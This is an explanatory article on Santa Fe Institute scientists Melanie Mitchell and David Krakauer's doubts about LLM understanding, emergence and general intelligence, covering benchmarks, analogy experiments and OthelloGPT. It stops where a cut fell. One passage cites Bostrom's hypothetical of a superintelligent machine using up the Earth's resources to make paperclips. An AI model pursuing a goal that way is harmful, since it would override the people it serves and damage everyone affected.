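# The Santa Fe Institute's scepticism about AI understanding and general intelligence

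## The institute, its cybernetic roots and the two scientists' earlier work

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer are complexity scientists at the Santa Fe Institute, a private research institute in New Mexico. Both question whether the AI systems behind today's chatbots understand the language they produce, whether their abilities are "emergent" in complexity science's sense of the word, and whether larger versions will lead to general intelligence. Neither rejects AI. Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked on AI for some four decades, told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was not one of the "die-hard AI haters" and that AI offers an incredible way to understand intelligence. Krakauer, an evolutionary biologist and the institute's president, told Middlebrooks (2025), in *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity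 science*, that he counts organisms as machines in the broad sense of mechanisms that burn fuel to do adaptive work, so his doubts about AI cannot rest on the idea that machines are inherently unable to think.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI is the loosest of these terms, and Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reported that people in the field dispute whether it "means anything coherent at all". The term came into use in the early 2000s. Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish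 Line?* that some computer scientists felt projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field, and they wanted a name for its original ambition.

### The Santa Fe Institute

George Cowan, David Pines, Stirling Colgate, Murray Gell-Mann, Nick Metropolis, Herb Anderson, Peter Carruthers and Richard Slansky founded the institute in 1984. It is an independent nonprofit that does theoretical research on complex systems, which have many interacting parts and joint behaviour that is hard to infer from those parts. Ant colonies, markets and brains are standard examples. The institute has a small resident faculty, postdoctoral researchers and a larger group of external members whose main posts are elsewhere. Its members include archaeologists, linguists and neuroscientists, but Krakauer told Middlebrooks that the core has to be people looking for principles common to all "problem-solving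 matter". The institute holds no official view on AI, and some of its members disagree with Mitchell and Krakauer about it.

### Cybernetics and the break of 1956

Cybernetics was the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback, control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. A system with negative feedback, such as a thermostat, detects the gap between its present state and an intended state and acts to reduce it. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued in 1943 that the same analysis applies to servomechanisms, animals and deliberate human action.

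Also in 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that circuits of nerve cells carry out logic. Their idealised neuron fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both are active, which is the logical operation "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". In *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, Olshausen and Hillar trace both the digital computer and the neural network to McCulloch and Pitts's paper.

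The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby moved from machines that hold a course to machines that adapt. His homeostat, built in the late 1940s, had four linked electrical units. When a disturbance pushed a unit's reading outside set limits, the unit kept changing its own connections at random until the whole machine settled. "Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System", which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, shows only that the simplest regulator among those that keep outcomes as steady as possible has one fixed response to each state of the system. "Model" here means that mapping from states to responses, which is much weaker than the internal mental models that Mitchell finds missing in LLMs.

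AI got its name at a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, who coined it, recalled decades later in his review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* that he chose it partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback "seemed misguided". He also wished neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. He thought the way forward was to program computers, whereas the cyberneticists had thought in terms of building special machines. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term from the start, one that tied together diverse problems for a funder. By McCarthy's account, the name also reflected a real technical disagreement with cybernetics, so marketing is at most part of the explanation.

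AI's break from cybernetics was also incomplete. Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him, but he did acknowledge McCulloch and Pitts. LLMs are neural networks, and they owe more to the pair's 1943 model of the neuron than to the symbol-manipulating programs that the Dartmouth group favoured. A preference for cybernetics over symbolic AI therefore does not by itself explain doubts about LLMs.

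### What the two scientists take from it

Krakauer edited *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* (2024), four volumes from the institute's press that reprint 89 twentieth-century papers with new commentaries. His introduction, also published separately as a short book, *The Complex World*, describes four lines of nineteenth-century work that later joined to form complexity science: entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation. Cybernetics belongs mostly to dynamics. He told Middlebrooks that cybernetics has "a legitimate claim" to be the embryo of complexity science, because it made goals a subject for mathematics and engineering. It dealt with things that act towards an end, whereas physics explains things by their prior causes.

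Krakauer also thinks Wiener became obsessed with feedback and so missed adaptation, computation and change, including the question of how a system comes to make its own targets rather than merely track one. If Wiener had asked what happens when two agents respond to each other, he argues, he would have arrived at the problems of game theory, which John von Neumann and others were working on at the time. The physicist James Crutchfield, a member of the institute, sees a closer link between cybernetics and current research. In *Requisite Complexity*, his commentary on the Conant and Ashby paper, he presents today's complex-systems research as a "revival and extension" of Wiener's cybernetics.

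In *The Complex World*, Krakauer points out that a brain and a cannonball obey the same physics, yet a useful theory of brains looks nothing like fundamental physics. He argues that finer measurement does not help, because the closer one looks, the harder it is to tell the complex thing from the simple one. A good theory of a complex system has to work with summary descriptions at a higher level. This idea matters more for his later views on AI than feedback does, and his argument about emergence in LLMs starts from it.

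It is harder to show that cybernetics influenced Mitchell, whose own work began with analogy. For the same collection she wrote *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, a commentary on Minsky's 1961 survey of AI. She observes that the Dartmouth workshop produced no dramatic advance but did set AI apart from related efforts, and that Minsky's paper foreshadows debates about intelligence that persist today. Writing about this history does not make her a follower of Wiener. Some of her arguments about the body resemble the cybernetic picture of a brain coupled to its surroundings, but when she set them out in 2021 she cited psychologists and linguists, not Wiener or Ashby.

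### Copycat and the letter strings

According to the Computing Research Association's profile *Melanie Mitchell*, Mitchell's doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan was about Copycat, a computer program that makes analogies. She developed it with her adviser, Douglas Hofstadter, and finished the thesis in 1990. Copycat works on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?"

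Most people describe the change from abc to abd as "replace the last letter by the next one in the alphabet". Applied to ijk, that rule yields ijl. It fails on xyz because z has no successor, and Hofstadter and Mitchell did not let the program wrap around to a. One literal answer is to replace the z with d, giving xyd. A more satisfying answer comes from noticing that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z the last. Read from left to right, abc moves forward from the start of the alphabet, while xyz read from right to left moves backward from its end. "Rightmost" then becomes "leftmost" and "successor" becomes "predecessor", so x changes to w, giving wyz. Mitchell's thesis calls this kind of substitution "conceptual slippage".

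Copycat has a network of concepts, such as "successor", "first" and "opposite", rather than a rule that leads to wyz. Related concepts can replace one another more readily when the relation between them is active. The program runs many small pieces of code, picked partly at random, which propose links and groupings among the letters or break up existing ones. A number called the temperature falls as these structures become more coherent, and the program's choices become less random as it falls. When the program fails to find a successor of z, the temperature rises, structures break up, and the program may then pair a with z. Most runs end at xyd, but the minority that reach wyz tend to finish at a lower temperature, which means their reading is more coherent by the program's own measure.

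Hofstadter and Mitchell liked the puzzle format because it needs almost no knowledge. Solving a puzzle depends instead on seeing which features of a situation matter and stretching a concept to fit a new case. People do the same when they apply an old experience to an unfamiliar problem, and this is how Mitchell came to regard analogy as central to intelligence. She still holds that view. She told Riley that dealing with novelty takes something like a collection of "world models", that analogy is very much part of that, and that she did not think LLMs yet had the capacity. Copycat is modest evidence that analogy is central to intelligence. Its builders put in every concept by hand, it learns nothing from one puzzle to the next, and it works only with letters. It shows one way flexible analogy could work, but leaves open whether a system that learns from text could develop the same ability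 differently. Mitchell later gave letter-string puzzles to LLMs as well.

### The books and the four fallacies

Mitchell has written for general readers since the 1980s. *Complexity: A Guided Tour* (2009) introduces the science of complex systems and includes a chapter on Copycat. *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) explains how neural networks recognise images, play games and process language, and ends with what she calls the barrier of meaning. In her Substack newsletter, which has the same name as the later book, she comments on new results as they come out. Her posts include "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?" (December 2024) and a two-part piece on LLMs and world models (February 2025).

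*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) is the fullest statement of her position before chatbots became widespread. The paper examines why AI forecasts go wrong, beginning with the field's record of "springs", when funding and confidence rise, and "winters", when both fall. Herbert Simon declared in 1960 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. When Mitchell finished her doctorate thirty years later, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She expected the cycle to continue and attributed the overconfidence to four fallacies.

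Mitchell criticises the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on a single task is a step towards general intelligence. Commentators said this of Deep Blue and of GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020. Mitchell borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The comparison suits Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but it suits GPT-3 less well. GPT-3 could pick up a variety of new tasks from a few examples in its input, which is at least a step towards generality.

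People also assume that a task is about as hard for machines as it is for them. The Google DeepMind researchers who built the Go program AlphaGo described Go as among the most challenging of domains. Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?", and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades, which children can play but which was far beyond any AI system in 2021. Walking down a crowded pavement is likewise easy for people and hard for machines. She listed chess, translation and "solving complex mathematical problems" among the things that had proved relatively easier for machines. If she is right, we can infer little about a system's common sense from its success at mathematics, or about its mathematical ability from its failure at something a child can do.

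The computer scientist Drew McDermott named the third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", in 1976. A programmer who labels a piece of code UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proving, and McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it understood. Mitchell's examples include an IBM executive's statement that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. She extends the point to tests. After programs outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar benchmarks, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a program can do well on such a test through shortcut learning, using incidental patterns in the data to get right answers without having the ability the test is named for. McDermott's warning also applies to Copycat, whose programmers chose the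 label "opposite". This is the most durable of the four points because it concerns only what a score measures and makes no forecast about what machines will do.

Mitchell last criticises the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She gives the example of a report which judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are probably enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. She remarks, "No body needed!" and cites research on embodied cognition, which suggests that even abstract concepts grow out of perception, movement and emotion. She then applies the argument to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a vastly intelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, on the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Mitchell replies that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality"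 separable from emotions and common sense.

That reply is weaker than it looks. Psychology and neuroscience study humans and other animals, but Bostrom's premise is about every possible mind, and how evolution built one kind does not rule out others. Mitchell also gave a talk titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* at an institute workshop, and the workshop's report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), is more careful. It argues that it would be too hasty to treat such features as mere quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system may need them to some degree. On this version, nobody knows whether they are necessary, a claim that is easier to defend but rules out much less. Mitchell has since moved in the same direction on whether intelligence requires a body. In the 2026 interview with Riley, she said she was agnostic, though she thought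 that having one certainly makes learning more efficient.

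## The 2023 paper on understanding and the first experiments

AI researchers were already arguing about whether LLMs understand language when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) surveyed the argument in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, a five-page article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They submitted it a month before ChatGPT came out, and the journal published it in March 2023. They ask whether LLMs understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense.

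According to the 2023 paper, researchers had broadly agreed until a few years earlier that AI systems did not understand the data they processed. Face-recognition software, for example, can match two photographs without understanding that faces belong to bodies. A key sign of this lack of understanding was brittleness, the tendency to make unpredictable errors and generalise poorly. LLMs ended the agreement by producing humanlike text and, in some cases, what looked like reasoning, although nobody had explicitly trained them to reason.

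### The two camps

One camp holds that LLMs understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. Its members cite the quality of the models' conversation, their benchmark scores and their improvement with more parameters and training data. Some also have a theory of how text alone could be enough. If a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, a network that learns those relations has learned an important part of the meaning.

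The other camp replies that predicting words teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, because the model has no experience of the world. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until the heat death of the universe. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", which a person connects to a sensation but an LLM can only connect to other words. The argument works well for sensations but is less persuasive for "felony" or "prime number", which people also learn largely through other words.

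Sceptics also explain why LLMs seem to understand by pointing to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to attribute understanding and agency to machines that show even a hint of humanlike behaviour. It is named after a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, which convinced some users that it understood them. The effect is a good reason to distrust impressions from conversation, but it is not evidence that a given system lacks understanding, and it does not explain high scores on tests with fixed answers.

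A 2022 survey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural-language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question concerned what is possible in principle, not whether GPT-3 understood anything. Only 36% thought text-only tests could measure understanding, so some researchers may have believed that a model could learn to understand language from text even though no text-only test could show it.

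### BERT and shortcut learning

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that benchmark scores can mislead, though they might seem safer evidence than impressions. Standard collections such as GLUE and SuperGLUE include tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Google's PaLM, an LLM with 540 billion parameters, often equalled or beat people on these tasks. Mitchell and Krakauer object, as Mitchell had in 2021, that names such as "reading comprehension" assume what the tests ought to show. Their main example of a misleading score involves BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model from Google.

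The test was the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The solver has to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fits the argument. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with about 80% for people with no training in the task.

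Niven and Kao then looked for patterns that might give answers away. In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained the word "not", and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. Other common words gave similar hints. When they gave BERT only the two statements, without the argument, its best run still reached 71%. Finally, they paired each item with a copy that negated the argument's claim and swapped the correct answer, so that every cue word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

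This is a clear case of shortcut learning, but it is stronger evidence about BERT than about later models. BERT had trained on 1,210 examples from the dataset whose cues it exploited, whereas researchers usually tested GPT-3 with a few examples at most. Mitchell and Krakauer extend the point to larger models by arguing that they can encode far more correlations, including ones that people would never notice. They think it possible that any such test will contain patterns that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Taken strictly, that would mean no score could ever be evidence that an LLM understands. Niven and Kao's method is more useful. They changed the test so that the suspected shortcut stopped working, then checked whether the score held up.

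### Concepts, causes and other kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer concede that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. They propose that it rests on concepts, meaning mental models of categories, situations, events and one's own inner state. Concepts form hierarchies and include knowledge of causes. They let people make robust predictions, generalisations and analogies, combine familiar ideas in new ways, and reason about what would have happened if things had been different. People also use concepts to test hypotheses by acting on the world and to explain their understanding to others.

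The article then describes these as "precisely the abilities lacking in current AI systems, including state-of-the-art LLMs", a claim that later results can test. It qualifies this in the same sentence by acknowledging that ever-larger LLMs had shown "limited sparks" of the abilities. Some of these abilities are easier to test than others. A researcher can give a model an unfamiliar analogy and mark its answer, but finding out whether the answer comes from a causal model takes evidence about the network's internal workings.

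They compare the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of planets with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles. Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a short law of gravity. Newton's account was more compact than Ptolemy's and identified a cause, which is why it applies to falling apples and comets as well as planets. Human understanding similarly needs little data, uses small models and identifies causes. This is close to Krakauer's view that a good theory of a complex system uses compact summaries. However, the comparison does not settle whether LLMs understand, because a very large network could contain compact models of particular things.

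The article closes with three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in LLMs, because they associate words only with other words rather than with experience? Do LLMs build something like human concepts, and does scaling improve those concepts? If LLMs do not build such concepts, can their vast systems of correlations do the same work as human understanding, or even support forms of reasoning that people cannot follow? Experiments can help answer the second and third questions, but no test score will settle whether understanding requires experience by definition.

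Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they can serve in place of understanding. They suggest that such success might count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Their examples are DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They expect statistical models to do best where a problem requires huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited and causes matter. They call for new methods for studying how each kind of intelligence works.

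The article is a survey that leans sceptical. Mitchell and Krakauer respond to the benchmark scores optimists cite by pointing to shortcut learning, but they offer no comparable rebuttal of the sceptics. They also state their own view that LLMs lack conceptual understanding. However, they do not conclude that LLMs will never understand, and they take seriously the possibility that machines already do so in their own way.

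### The case for understanding and the pragmatic reply

The best-known defender of LLM understanding in the article is Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher. Conversations with the company's LaMDA model had convinced him that such systems understand many concepts "in a very real sense". In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he rejects the complaint that machine learning is "just statistics". He argues that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense", and that much of intelligence consists of dialogue and is therefore social. He challenges sceptics to name an observation that would separate real understanding from its statistical imitation. Niven and Kao had done that for BERT, since a system that understood the arguments would have kept its score on the balanced items. His position is much stronger when a model also passes the altered versions of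 a test.

In *Large Language Models*, a reply presented at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues list Mitchell and Krakauer among the critics of LLMs, but attribute to them only a weak form of the view that these models just predict words. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish what a network is trained to do from what it learns in the process. LLMs form internal representations of grammatical structure and of relations between meanings without being directly trained to do so. In one experiment, a model trained only on lists of moves in a board game came to represent the state of the board. This is evidence that prediction can produce an internal model of a situation, at least in a small artificial world.

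The second half of their paper is about what people mean by "real" understanding. Nobody can observe another person's mental states. We attribute them because this helps us predict behaviour, as when we see someone running towards a bus stop and assume they want to catch the bus. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that attributing understanding to an LLM can be justified in the same way, if it helps people use the system and predict what it will do. They accept that scientists may need more from the concept of understanding, such as a fit with established theories of the mind.

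This pragmatic account removes the need to prove that a hidden essence of understanding is present or absent, but brittleness remains a problem. Anyone who credited BERT with understanding arguments would have wrongly expected it to do well on the balanced items. Robustness therefore matters on both accounts, and Mitchell's group set out to measure it.

### ConceptARC

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language, only basic notions of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) saw two weaknesses in the corpus. Many puzzles were hard even for people,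 and solving one did not show that a program could use the same concept elsewhere.

ConceptARC, their alternative, covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". For each concept they made ten puzzles by hand, each with three test grids, for a total of 30 tasks per concept and 480 overall. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only objects of the same shape. In another it must keep lines that run in the same direction, and in a third it must compare two halves of a grid. A solver that relied on a quirk of one puzzle should fail on the others.

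With three guesses allowed per task, people scored 91% overall, the best program from a 2020 ARC competition scored 52%, and GPT-4 scored 25%. The researchers excluded 67 of 482 participants for inattention or inadequate explanations. This probably raised the human score, but not by enough to explain the gap. People's mistakes were often near misses. For example, one participant correctly copied an object to its new place but deleted the original.

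The competition program, which searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, scored twice as high as GPT-4, though its designer did not think it brought general intelligence any closer. A moderate score on ConceptARC is therefore poor evidence that a system has grasped the concepts. The variation between concept groups is more informative. The program solved 77% of tasks about extending a line to a boundary but only 23% of those about copying.

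Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) judged the prompt in their group's first test of GPT-4 too simple. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, they gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and a solved example, and it reached 33%. They also tested GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, to address the objection that people had seen pictures while GPT-4 had received rows of numbers. On the 48 simplest tasks, people scored 95%, GPT-4 working from text scored 69%, and GPT-4V scored at most 25%. But GPT-4V could not reliably read the grids, and sometimes stated the right rule while describing the answer wrongly, so its low score reflects poor vision at least as much as poor abstraction. The text result is better evidence that GPT-4 lacked humanlike abstraction in 2023. Later models scored far higher.

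### Reordered alphabets

In her other experiments, Mitchell returned to the letter strings of Copycat. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, had reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting training data, and tested it with a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell applied the same idea more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They extended the work later that year in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

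Hodel and West's alphabet puts all 26 letters in a scrambled order, so memorised sequences don't help, even though the relation is the same as in a familiar puzzle. One stretch runs b f z t n j, and the last six letters are p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to? In this alphabet n comes straight after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

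Lewis and Mitchell reordered between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, and in some puzzles replaced letters with other symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with altered ones, and worst with symbols. The gap between people and models narrowed on harder puzzles because people struggled too. When a puzzle combined three complications, such as reversed order and doubled letters, people scored 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

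Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered the first of these papers in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into numbered positions, which requires counting, a known weakness of LLMs. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and scored about as well as people. Without code it did clearly worse. Of its 50 errors with code, 23 (46%) followed a less abstract but valid rule, such as swapping two positions instead of sorting the letters. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share, 39%, in people's errors. Webb and his colleagues acknowledged that a person would not solve the puzzle by writing code.

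Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that p is the 21st letter to see which letter follows c. Their control test supports this, because GPT-4 was right every time it was asked directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet. It therefore had the information that the simplest puzzles require. Webb and his colleagues also used puzzles that skip a letter, where counting is a more plausible obstacle.

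However, they also let GPT-4 write out its reasoning when it had code, and told it to give only its answer when it did not, so some of the improvement may have come from working step by step. Their result still shows that GPT-4 could often find the right relation in an unfamiliar alphabet, so its failures were not due to a general inability to make analogies. Lewis and Mitchell's result shows that, without such help, its performance did not carry over to new alphabets as people's did.

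The results of another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests are harder to explain by counting. In a digit matrix, the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows a pattern. With the blank in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81%, above the human score of 72%. When the researchers moved the blank to other positions, GPT-4 fell to 48% while people scored 77%, even though GPT-4 could identify where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols, by contrast, made little difference to the scores of GPT-4 or people.

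The title of the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), limits the finding to GPT models, but a later GPT model has since scored higher. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet puzzles each. One was GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, which is an LLM trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. At its high-effort setting, it solved 99% of the puzzles based on adjacent letters and 97% of those that skipped a letter, where people in an earlier study had scored 51.5%. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved only 59% and 29.5%. The weakness that Lewis and Mitchell measured on these puzzles therefore does not apply to LLMs in general.

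## Emergence, general intelligence and superintelligence

Much of the excitement about scaling came from reports that LLMs acquire new abilities suddenly as they grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. Three-digit addition became the standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If abilities arrive like this, a larger model might acquire others that nobody has thought to test for, including dangerous ones.

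### Sudden jumps and partial credit

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the rest, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>4</sup>. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of p of about 32%, 53% and 95%. These values rise much more steadily than the scores, especially as the last step covers a thirteenfold increase in model size. The three scores were weak evidence of a sudden jump in any case, because there is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters to show how the rise happened.

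CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the sudden jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit. A committee of the US House of Representatives called the earlier paper, by Wei and colleagues, "debunked". CSET is more cautious. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scores might hide gradual progress, and such scores may still be the ones that matter, since a model that can almost add is not much use. Schaeffer and colleagues also devised their smoother scores after others had reported the jumps. It is still unclear whether anyone can find such a score in advance for an ability more complicated than addition.

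*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which sharp improvements remained even with continuous scores. It also describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. This study tracked changes within each model during training, whereas Wei and colleagues had compared finished models of different sizes.

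### A stricter meaning of emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer (a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University) and Mitchell object to the terms of this argument. They argue that emergence, in complexity science, means that a system has reorganised in a way that permits a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. Coarse-graining is the step from the fine details to the few variables in that description. On their account, being sudden or surprising does not make a property emergent.

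Their main example is a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and its equations predict the flow with no terms for individual molecules. Anyone who knows the bulk quantities gains almost nothing by learning what a particular molecule is doing, and this doesn't require any abrupt change.

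In an LLM, the network's weights and activity correspond to the molecules. To show that addition had emerged in this sense, a researcher would have to find a few internal variables, perhaps representing digits and carries, that predict the model's answers without reference to individual weights. A score of 80% cannot show whether such variables exist.

Krakauer and colleagues then separate two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed it to. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and LLMs, absorb their structure from a complicated environment. Emergence can occur in these too, as when birds following local rules form a flock, but it is harder to establish because training can adjust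 every part of a network towards the desired result. A computer program may fail until its programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but this sudden improvement is not emergence.

They also doubt the popular comparison with phase transitions such as freezing. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of an LLM combines a vast body of text with billions of interdependent parameters. By contrast, *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison "concrete and rigorous".

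Krakauer and colleagues think the term usually applies when at least some of five conditions hold. The table gives the evidence they discuss for each.

| Condition | Meaning | Evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | One study links a sudden fall in error to new internal structure for syntax |
| Criticality | A rapid change, like a phase transition, produces such an organisation | Benchmark scores jump, but nobody has shown that LLMs have distinct phases |
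| Compression | The system works better by using compressed internal representations | OthelloGPT, with caveats |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | A few examples, mostly outside large LLMs |
| Generalization | What the system learns on one task helps it with different ones | LLMs can extrapolate some physical processes, but several reported abilities proved fragile |

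This standard is demanding but can be met. The paper accepts one case, an image-recognition network whose weights changed to a different statistical pattern just as its performance began to improve. The change that Olsson and colleagues observed also looks like a good candidate, because they linked the better performance to an internal mechanism: small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

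### OthelloGPT

The best-known evidence for an internal model comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as an LLM on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Discs change colour during the game, so the list of moves does not directly give the current position. The team then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, which successfully read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as possible emergence through compression, since one board position summarises everything in a long list of moves that affects which moves are legal next.

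Their first reservation is that a later analysis concluded that the network had learned a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules rather than one compact model. They also see only weak evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves, since a probe can find information that a network never uses.

The second reservation seems too strong. Li and colleagues also altered the activity that encoded the board, and the network's predictions changed to match the new position. The paper calls the representations "causally relevant" shortly before it describes the causal evidence as weak. The heuristics are a more serious problem, because the definition of emergence requires compactness. Even so, a network could use many clumsy rules to work out the position and then use that position as a summary for its next move.

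The paper concludes that the evidence for emergent capabilities in LLMs is incomplete. It considers internal world models more suggestive of emergence than sudden jumps in performance or abilities that nobody trained for.

### Finding or definition

Havlík (2025) uses a different definition in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* and reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers neural networks genuinely emergent because nobody can derive their behaviour from the simple operations of their neurons. He cites an experiment in which changing one weight by about 10<sup>-10</sup> before training had as much effect as choosing a whole new set of starting weights. CSET similarly calls every ability of a neural network emergent, because developers specify how the network learns but not how it should produce a result.

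These definitions conflict, so much of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Havlík stresses how hard it is to derive the whole from its parts, while Krakauer and colleagues require that the whole be easy to describe without referring to its parts. A network that nobody could ever summarise would clearly be emergent by Havlík's definition but not by theirs.

The Santa Fe paper does make the empirical claim that researchers had not found the necessary internal reorganisation behind most LLM abilities. Interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of networks, could overturn that claim one ability at a time. The paper does not set a limit on what LLMs can do. Krakauer and colleagues say they do not know which tasks can be solved just by making models larger, and they expect many LLM capabilities to exceed human ones.

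### More with less

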